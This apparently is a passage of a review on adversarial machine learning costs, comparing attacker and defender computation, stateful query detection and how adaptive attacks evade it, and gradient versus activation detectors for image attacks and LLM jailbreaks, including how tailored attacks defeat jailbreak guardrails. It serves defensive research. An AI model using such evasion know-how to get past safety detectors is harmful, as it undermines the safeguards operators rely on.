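*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Umeå University, concludes that attackers have a computational advantage over defenders. The theoretical argument concerns support vector machines, which classify each new input by comparing it with selected training examples. Training one on n examples takes on the order of n² comparisons or more. An attack takes time proportional to the number of steps multiplied by the number of inputs it alters, so Meyers describes its running time as linear.

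That description leaves out how the work in each step depends on the training set. The classifier has to compare the input with its stored examples, whose number approaches 2nE according to a formula Meyers cites, where n is the number of training examples and E is the error rate. With 100,000 training examples and an error rate of 15%, it stores about 30,000. A 1,000-step attack on one input then takes about 3 × 10⁷ comparisons, while training takes at least about 10¹⁰. One attack therefore takes only about 0.3% as much computation as training, but a few hundred would take as much. Meyers acknowledges that strong attacks take more computation than building the model only when the attacker wants a very large number of adversarial examples.

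The experiments suggest that attackers rarely need a long search. Across many attack settings on support vector machines, the correlation between an attack's running time and the errors it caused was only 0.18. Retraining the classifier on adversarial examples made training slower and often made the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs, yet strong attacks still took only milliseconds to find. For neural networks, Meyers reports that attackers can spend a few cents to break models that cost several dollars to train. Deeper versions of a standard image classifier were no more robust than shallower ones, so adding layers may raise F without making the model more robust.

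Defenders may be able to save money by using lower-precision hardware. Meyers found that inexpensive 8-bit graphics cards gave better robustness and lower costs than common 32-bit ones. But low precision can mask gradients, so this finding needs to be confirmed with attacks that don't depend on them.

The thesis compares attacks with training, which an operator does once for all later inputs, so it doesn't measure whether the attacker or the defender needs more computation when a detector screens live traffic. It does support the narrower claim that a lack of computing power seldom stops an attacker. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) gives this claim some further support. It found diminishing returns when an attack used more computation on each step, so an attacker whose gradients took more computation could probably shorten the search without losing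 much.

### What practitioners see

Both sides of this argument assume that attackers compute gradients. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) looked for signs of this in practice by searching a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures. The search returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

Apruzzese and colleagues then examined a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. They went through about 4,600 of these before they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the others differed from anything in the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

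The 100 suspicious pages used simple tricks. Twenty-five changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo and 20 cropped the image, and some pages used more than one trick. Phishers have used similar methods for decades to confuse software that reads text in images. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the phishers probably didn't use gradients, but say they cannot prove it, because a finished page doesn't show how its maker designed it.

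The sample is also limited to pages that left the detector uncertain. A strong gradient attack could make the detector confidently accept a page, and that page would not be in the sample. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that gradient attacks are rare.

Where attackers do build adversarial examples, labour may cost more than computation. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the expense lies in engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common signature, not in the optimisation. A defender who hides the gradient could add to that work, though an attacker who has solved the problem once can reuse the solution.

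A 2021 contest shows that a single measure can badly misrepresent an attacker's effort. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded on every page.

| Final rank | Queries | Time and people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two people, last submission on day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Not reported |
| 3 | 608 | One person, last submission on day 12 |
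| 4 | 9,982 | Mostly automated, probably little human effort |

The winners used the fewest queries but were the last to finish. They had planned an automated attack that needed many queries, then switched to careful manual changes when they saw how few the leading team was using. They deliberately waited for part of their 42 days, so they worked for less time than the dates suggest. Still, the fourth-placed team's 9,982 queries may have cost less than the winners' 320 once labour is included. These figures come from 2021 and don't measure how much of that labour AI coding tools now replace.

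Real systems also put obstacles in front of the model that are unrelated to its gradients. Facebook's spam defence, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has four layers. The first looks for automated activity and blocks rapid, repeated queries. The second checks whether an account obtained its access legitimately, and the third looks for unusual behaviour. The last layer judges the content itself, often with the kind of deep network that researchers attack. A blocked user usually can't tell which layer was responsible, so it's hard to learn anything useful from the refusal.

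*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same argument to systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders normally can't see such a model's gradients or query it freely, and they can't change network traffic as freely as pixels. The paper therefore argues that most defences against gradient attacks in this field take a lot of resources for little benefit. Its claim that no real intruder is known to have used gradients comes from earlier work by Apruzzese and others, so it isn't independent evidence.

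If most attackers never try to compute gradients, making gradients expensive deters almost nobody, and the operator is spending computation to detect a rare kind of attack. The exception is a valuable target whose model attackers can copy, since even a rare attack can do great damage there.

### What queries cost an attacker

An attacker who can neither copy the network nor build a good substitute has to learn from the service's answers. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that the number of queries is a poor measure of what this costs. On a service that blocks harmful pictures, uploading a harmless one costs almost nothing, while uploading one that the filter catches can lead to a suspended account. They write the cost as

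cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged.

Q_total is the number of queries, and c₀ is the base amount of computation each one requires. Q_flagged is the number of queries the classifier flags as adversarial, and c_flagged is the additional computation each of those requires.

Six attacks on an ImageNet classifier needed a median of 328 to 9,731 queries per image, and the classifier would have flagged at least half of those queries. It would have flagged 244 of the 328 queries made by the attack that needed the fewest. If an ordinary query costs a tenth of a cent and each flagged query costs the attacker a $1 account, that attack costs about $244 per image, nearly all of it for accounts. The service's computation for those queries is only 656F, including a gradient detector that adds 1F to each. In this situation, the attacker can easily end up spending more than the defender.

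The result depends on how strictly the operator responds. If the operator closes an account only after ten flagged queries, the same attack costs about $25. Debenedetti and colleagues also designed attacks that reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. By one measure, their stealthiest attack needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries as before, so it is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs about 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one. They warn that real costs are hard to estimate and vary between services, and recommend reporting both query counts so that others can apply their own prices.

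### Stateful detection

An operator can also look for signs of an attack across queries. When gradients are unavailable, many attacks submit long runs of slightly different inputs to find out which changes help. Each query may look harmless on its own, so stateful detection keeps a record of earlier queries and flags new ones that are too similar to them.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a version that works in three steps:

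1. A small network converts each image into a short list of numbers, called an encoding. Its designers train it to give similar-looking images similar encodings, even if someone has rotated or shifted one of them.
2. The detector finds the k most similar earlier queries from the same account and calculates their average distance from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector reports an attack. The operator can then close the account, either at once or after a random delay that makes it harder to tell which query caused the alarm.

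Fifty slightly altered copies of one photograph have a smaller average distance between their encodings than fifty unrelated photographs. The detector needs no gradient from the protected network, and storing encodings takes less space than storing the images. Chen and colleagues measure the detector's success by the burden it puts on the attacker, counted as the number of accounts the attacker has to open.

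Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of training images would cause an alarm if they arrived in random order. At that rate, a service with 10⁸ queries a day would raise 100,000 false alarms daily. The true number could be higher, because people often upload several almost identical photographs in a row, and randomly ordered training images don't reproduce this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a working service may need a lower false alarm rate.

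An attacker who prepares an adversarial example on another network can submit it in a single query, which leaves no pattern for stateful detection to find. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend combining stateful detection with a separate defence against such examples.

Later designs changed how the detector stores and compares queries.

| Defence | Record of queries | Comparison | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
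| Chen and colleagues | Separate for each account | Average distance to the 50 nearest encodings | Close the account |
| Blacklight | Shared across all accounts | Nearest match among short codes made from groups of pixels | Reject the query |
| PIHA | Shared across all accounts | Nearest match among codes based on visual features | Reject the query |
| IIoT-SDA, for malware | Separate for each account | Distance to the 11 nearest encodings | Reject the query |

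If a service records queries from all accounts together, attackers can't escape detection by spreading their queries over many accounts. The Blacklight paper reports that every attack it tested failed. It assumes that the service clears its record once a day, and estimates that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest attack.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that attackers who adapt to a defence's rejections can raise their success rate from almost zero to almost 100% against all four designs, with a practical number of queries. The three-year estimate held only for an attacker who kept using the original method. Feng and colleagues also tried several modified versions of the defences, which did not solve the problem.

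Tuning can improve these defences only up to a point, because a looser definition of "similar" catches more attacks but also more ordinary users, and a stricter one catches fewer of both. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of these defences in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. The limits depend on how the defence represents its inputs.

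Stateful detection can still be useful as one layer among several. It takes little computation, and an attacker who evades it must do extra work and still faces account checks and rate limits. But the results show that neither an attacker's lack of gradients nor a record of past queries is a dependable barrier.

### Attack costs that are still falling

Estimates of the computing resources an attacker needs can also go out of date. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, made approximate input gradients much faster to compute by predicting them from quantities in the forward pass, though the resulting attacks succeeded less often. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, removed a memory barrier to computing gradients through detectors that use diffusion models to recognise AI-generated images, so the memory needed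 no longer grows with the number of diffusion steps.

Defenders may be able to use such savings too, but a design that relies on gradients requiring a lot of computation loses protection each time someone finds a more efficient way to compute them.

### Measuring what attackers spend

Researchers have little direct data on attackers' budgets. Apruzzese and colleagues found that only three of 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Operators could help by publishing how many queries, accounts and days successful attackers used. They cannot observe computation on an attacker's own machines, so Apruzzese and colleagues also call for forensic methods that could show whether someone used gradients to make an adversarial example.

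A paid contest could provide the missing figures sooner. Organisers could run the same classifier with no detector, with a gradient detector and with a gradient-free detector, and offer a reward for each successful attack. Teams would record their working hours, computing time, queries and accounts, and the operator would record what each detector cost to run. Some teams should have a copy of the network and others only its outputs, because the effort an attack takes differs so much between the two groups.

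A useful evaluation would compare how much each detector adds to the cost of a successful attack with how much that attack is worth. If a gradient detector raises the cost from $16 to $160 and success is worth $100, it can deter the attacker even though the operator spends far more in total. If success is worth $10,000, the same increase would have little effect on the attacker's decision.

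## Whether gradient signals justify their cost over cheaper signals

The main purpose of computing gradients is to catch attacks that other detectors miss, though it also makes attacks take more work. An input gradient adds about F of computation per input. An operator could use the same amount to classify a smoothed copy of the input, or use almost none to run a linear probe. A gradient is therefore worth computing only if it reveals more than those alternatives do. Few of the many published comparisons of detectors test a gradient detector against one that needs less computation under equal conditions.

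### Eight detectors without gradients

Aldahdooh and colleagues tested eight detectors of adversarial images against the same attacks on four datasets. They describe GraN but didn't test it, and none of the eight uses gradients to detect attacks. Their results show how well gradient-free detectors work and what resources they need. The table lists their ratings of each detector's training time, extra storage and delay per input, along with its average results on CIFAR-10 across 18 attack settings. In all 18, the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector.

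| Detector | What it examines | Training time | Storage | Delay | Attacks caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | Activation patterns within and between layers | High | High | High | 79% | 10% |
| LID | Distances to neighbouring activations | High | Low | Low | 67% | 10% |
| SFAD | Confidence of several extra classifiers | Medium | High | None | 52% | 11% |
| NSS | Pixel statistics typical of natural images | Medium | Low | None | 48% | 7% |
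| KD+BU | Density of activations, and uncertainty when random units are off | High | Low | Low | 46% | 4% |
| Feature squeezing | Change in the prediction on simplified copies | Low | None | Medium | 44% | 5% |
| DNR | Confidence of extra classifiers on late layers | High | High | None | 27% | 10% |
| MagNet | Error when a second network rebuilds the image | Medium | Medium | Low | 10% | 1% |

The most accurate detector, NIC, was also the most demanding, so leaving out gradients doesn't guarantee a cheap detector.

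The ranking depends heavily on the attacks. KD+BU caught 99.9% of the strongest PGD examples but less than 0.1% of the strongest fast-gradient-sign examples. Against attacks that used only the classifier's outputs, SFAD's average rose to 93% while NIC's fell to 58%. NIC caught every example of every attack on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, but only 44% of the weakest fast-gradient-sign examples on CIFAR-10. Its perfect scores on the harder dataset are more likely to come from the experimental setup than from better detection.

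### A detector that never sees the classifier

Moitra, Kim and Panda (2022), in *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*, proposed a detector that takes only the image as input. It has three convolutional layers and about 5,900 weights. Training pushes the average size of each layer's outputs towards a low target for ordinary images and a higher one for adversarial images. The detector flags an image if its last-layer average exceeds the 95th percentile of the averages for a sample of ordinary images.

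Moitra and colleagues report that their detector needs 10 to 100 times fewer operations and parameters than all earlier detectors. Their table compares it with six of these, none of them gradient-based. The table mostly supports the claim for parameters, where five of the six need 11 to 89 times as many, but not for operations. Their detector uses 500,000 operations, while the same five use between 477,000 and 6 million. Only one of them uses more than ten times as many, and one uses slightly fewer. The table lists the sixth, feature squeezing, at 10 billion operations and 10 billion parameters.

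Each operation in that table is a dot product, which combines many multiplications. If the layers work at the full 32-by-32 size of a CIFAR image, each weight is used in 1,024 multiplications, and the whole detector needs about 6 million. That is roughly 2% of a forward pass through ResNet-110, still far less than the 100% that an input gradient adds.

The detector is less reliable when the changes to the input are small. On CIFAR-100, its AUC was 0.98 against the fast gradient sign method and 0.97 against PGD, but 0.79 against the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.5, no better than guessing, against FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Moitra and colleagues explain that such changes barely affect the layers' outputs.

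Gradients could fill this gap, since Li and colleagues' gradient maps revealed most attacks of this kind. But the classifier's confidence is also low on such attacks, so a gradient detector that beats an image-only detector on them may not beat a simple confidence check.

### Gradients and activations on the same language model

The most direct comparisons of gradients and activations come from 2026 and concern jailbreaks, so they are only indirect evidence about altered images. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of detector on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. They also measured false alarms on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a shopkeeper's question about how shoplifters work.

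| Detector | Signal | Jailbreaks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | Dangerous-sounding prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff | Estimated gradient of the refusal loss | 90% | 5% | 12% |
| GradSafe | Parameter gradients | 71% | 4% | 9% |
| MTK | Ranking of similar stored activations, layer by layer | 95% | 5% | 2% |
| HiddenDetect | Similarity of activations to a "refusal" direction | 83% | 5% | 6% |
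| SaP | Learned boundaries around safe activations | 73% | 4% | 3% |
| HSF | Small classifier on the last layer's activations | 38% | 5% | 32% |

Neither gradients nor activations are consistently better for detection. Two activation detectors clearly caught more than GradSafe, a third caught about as much, and HSF caught far less. The detectors differ much more in how much computation they need. GradSafe needs a backward pass through nearly the whole model and Gradient Cuff needs up to 110 answers from the model, while HiddenDetect compares activations that the model has already computed with a stored direction. On these results, an operator with a fixed budget has little reason to start with gradients.

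Attacks tailored to each detector removed most of the differences. On Vicuna, GradSafe and the three activation detectors (HiddenDetect, SaP and HSF) caught none of the tailored attacks. On Llama-2, GradSafe caught 12% and the activation detectors caught between 0% and 28%. MTK, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues designed themselves, caught 76% on Llama-2 and 85% on Vicuna. MTK relies on rankings of stored examples, which have no useful derivative, so the attack on it had to optimise a differentiable substitute. Some of MTK's lead may therefore be due to gradient masking.

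A second comparison appears to favour gradients. Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested GradSafe and JBShield, an activation detector, in *HE-Guardrail*, using a version of Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters that processes encrypted prompts. Averaged over six kinds of jailbreak, GradSafe blocked 38% of the attempts and JBShield 23%. Out of 1,805 harmless prompts, GradSafe rejected three and JBShield one. The encryption changed only 0.3% of the detectors' decisions, so these results should also hold for unencrypted prompts. GradSafe needed about 110 gigabytes of extra memory and JBShield about 5, but those figures apply only to encrypted data.

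But the model refuses most of these jailbreaks without any detector, and only 11.0% of the attempts produced a harmful answer. The rate was still 11.0% with JBShield and 10.8% with GradSafe, so GradSafe stopped only about one in fifty of the jailbreaks that would have worked. Llama Guard lowered the rate to 7.1% but rejected 33 of the harmless prompts. In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues had found a similarly small drop for GradSafe on similar attacks, from 9.98% to 9.80%.

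One possible reason is that GradSafe looks for the changes that would make the model more likely to answer "Sure", and a successful jailbreak has already made that answer likely. Sheta and colleagues similarly report that successful attacks that escalate gradually over a conversation were hard to tell apart from harmless exchanges. A detection rate that includes failed attacks can hide this problem. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which studies models that control robots or simulated bodies, avoids hiding it by measuring both how often a detector fails to step in and how often the harm happens.

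### Why published figures rarely compare

Researchers report a detector's computational demands as operations, parameters, seconds, gigabytes, star ratings or ratios, and whether those demands look low or high can depend on the measure.

| Detector | One published figure | Another published figure |
|---|---|---|
| NIC | Adds up to 28% to the running time of a 50-layer network | 102 seconds per small image |
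| Feature squeezing | No extra storage | 10 billion parameters |
| LID | Very little storage, counting only its final classifier | 307,266 stored numbers, counting its reference images |

Differences in hardware, software, and rules for what to count explain such gaps. Ratios also depend on the baseline, as with Grad Detect and GRADE. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* divides a protected agent's total task time by the unprotected agent's, so the same delay gives a smaller ratio on a longer task.

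Detection figures have similar problems. Some designers train their detector on the same attack they use to test it, while others use no adversarial examples in training. The figures also depend on the choice of ordinary inputs. Sheta and colleagues found that thresholds set on synthetic harmless conversations didn't carry over to real ones.

Two detectors with the same AUC can also perform very differently at a low false positive rate. Suppose detector A scores 90% of adversarial inputs above every ordinary input and scores the other 10% at random. Its AUC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Detector B scores every adversarial input above 95% of ordinary inputs but below the remaining 5%, so its AUC is also 0.95. At a false positive rate of 1%, A catches about 90% of attacks and B catches none.

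In the earlier example of a million inputs, 100 of them adversarial, a detector that catches 95% of attacks with a 5% false positive rate would catch 95 attacks and raise about 50,000 false alarms. About one alarm in 527 would be correct. On a test set with equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial inputs, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct on the real service, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%.

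Most published tests are too small to measure a false alarm rate of 0.01%. At that rate, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would produce one false alarm on average, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues set their thresholds with 200 prompts. None of the comparisons above could show even a large difference between gradient and activation detectors at this rate.

### What a robust detector would imply

Some detection claims are so strong that they are implausible whatever signal the detector uses. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a result that helps to identify them. A detector is robust up to a distance ε if it accepts and correctly classifies the original input, and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. Anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that gives the right answer for every altered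 version within ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all inputs within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that one.

Suppose ε is 8 brightness steps and an attacker raises a pixel from 100 to 104. If the detector rejects the image, the search covers values from 100 to 108 for that pixel. The original lies in this range, so the search must find an acceptable image. The image it finds may differ from the original, but it is at most 4 steps from the attacked image and therefore at most 8 from the original. The detector is robust up to that distance, so the label is right.

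The classifier is useless in practice because it would have to search about 10²⁹³¹ images, given nine possible values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. But the construction needs no new training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data seems to limit classifiers' robustness more than a shortage of computation does. If so, a detection claim at distance ε is about as surprising as the same claim for a classifier at ε/2, and researchers have tested robust classifiers much more thoroughly.

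To check a detector's figures this way, one subtracts its false positive rate, its rate of missed attacks and the classifier's error rate on ordinary images from 100%. The detector in the million-input example has 5% false positives and misses 5% of attacks, so if its classifier errs on 5% of ordinary images, the result is 85%. If those rates held for every possible attack of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they would imply a classifier that is right at least 85% of the time under attacks of up to 4/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison managed 79%, so a detector that caught 95% of all such attacks would be a breakthrough even if it raised 50,000 false alarms a day.

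Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers more robust than the best then known. One detector's claimed results on CIFAR-10 implied 56% accuracy at a distance where the best classifier reached 10%. The usual explanation is that the designers tested only fixed attacks, or adaptive attacks that were too weak. The detector by Yu and colleagues, which counts gradient steps, was among the 12, though by a small margin (7% compared with 5%). A later attack defeated it, so a detector that passes the check, or nearly passes it, may still not be robust.

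The check requires pairs of false positive and detection rates, so it can't be applied to papers that report only an AUC. It also requires a distance measure under which the size of two combined changes can't exceed the sum of their individual sizes, which rules out stickers placed on an object and most jailbreaks. The benchmark also changes as classifiers improve. Within those limits, the check applies equally to detectors that use gradients, activations or pixels, so computing a gradient doesn't make an implausible detection rate more believable.

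### Gradients as the second test in a cascade

An operator doesn't have to choose one signal for every input. Suppose a cheap test costs 0.01F and flags 5% of inputs, and a gradient test that costs 3F then checks only those. The average added cost is

0.01F + 0.05 × 3F = 0.16F,

about a nineteenth of the cost of running the gradient test on everything. The table assumes that each test catches 95% of attacks with 5% false positives, that their errors are independent, and that 100 of a million inputs are adversarial.

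| Arrangement | Average added cost | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap test only | 0.01F | 95 | 50,000 |
| Gradient test only | 3F | 95 | 50,000 |
| Cascade: alarm only if both tests flag the input | 0.16F | 90 | 2,500 |
| Both tests on everything: alarm if either flags it | 3.01F | Nearly 100 | 97,500 |

The cascade runs the gradient test only on inputs that the low-compute test flags, so it can't catch more than 95% of attacks. If the two tests' errors are independent, it catches 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and reduces false alarms by a factor of 20.

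It is optimistic to assume that the two tests raise false alarms independently. A blurred photograph may have both low confidence and a large gradient, so the tests would often raise the same false alarm. If the gradient test flagged half of the ordinary inputs that reached it, 25,000 false alarms would remain. An informed attacker also needs to fool only one of the two tests, and will choose the weaker one. The average computation per input depends on how many ordinary inputs the first test flags. If a batch of noisy images made it flag 50% of inputs, the average would rise to 1.51F.

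In a cascade, the gradient adds only 0.15F on average, so the extra computation is much easier to justify. However, the gradient must then separate attacks from ordinary inputs that already look suspicious, which is harder than separating them from typical inputs. None of the comparisons above measures how well gradients do this.

### An experiment that would settle the question

*Learning to Verify* (2026) attacks each image detector using that detector's own score. Almost all of these attacks got past a simple detector trained on activations, but the paper's trained verifier did much better. A better comparison of gradients with cheaper signals could use the same approach while controlling more strictly for compute.

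Researchers would use one image classifier and one language model to compare detectors that add the same amount of computation. With a budget of F, the computation for one forward pass, they would compare an input gradient with a second forward pass on an altered copy of the input. With almost no added computation, they would compare the last layer's gradient, which Razmjoo and colleagues use in GradID, with confidence scores and linear probes. They would run all the detectors on the same hardware and report operations, seconds and memory for each.

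The most informative experiment would train one detector on confidence and activations, and another on those signals plus the gradient, with the same number of adjustable parameters. The difference in their performance would measure what the gradient contributes. Lust and Condurache's comparison of GraN with a gradient-free baseline came close to this, but left out adversarial examples.

The ordinary inputs should be at least 100,000 samples of real traffic. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, that many inputs would produce about 100 false alarms, enough to measure the rate to within about 10%. At 0.01%, they would produce about ten, enough only for a rough estimate.

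Researchers should give attackers full knowledge of each detector and count only attacks that fool the model. An attack on a gradient detector has to differentiate a score that already contains a derivative, which takes around 4F per step instead of 2F. Researchers should therefore run the attacks twice, once with equal computation and once with equal numbers of steps, to find out whether a gradient detector resists attacks or only slows them down. They should also check every detector for gradient masking.

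The gradient is worth F of compute, on systems that can run a backward pass, if adding it catches clearly more of the successful attacks at a 0.1% false positive rate than adding a second forward pass does. If it helps only on inputs flagged by a test that needs little compute, it should be used in a cascade that computes it for those inputs alone. If the gain disappears once the detector also has the classifier's confidence, operators can leave out the backward pass.
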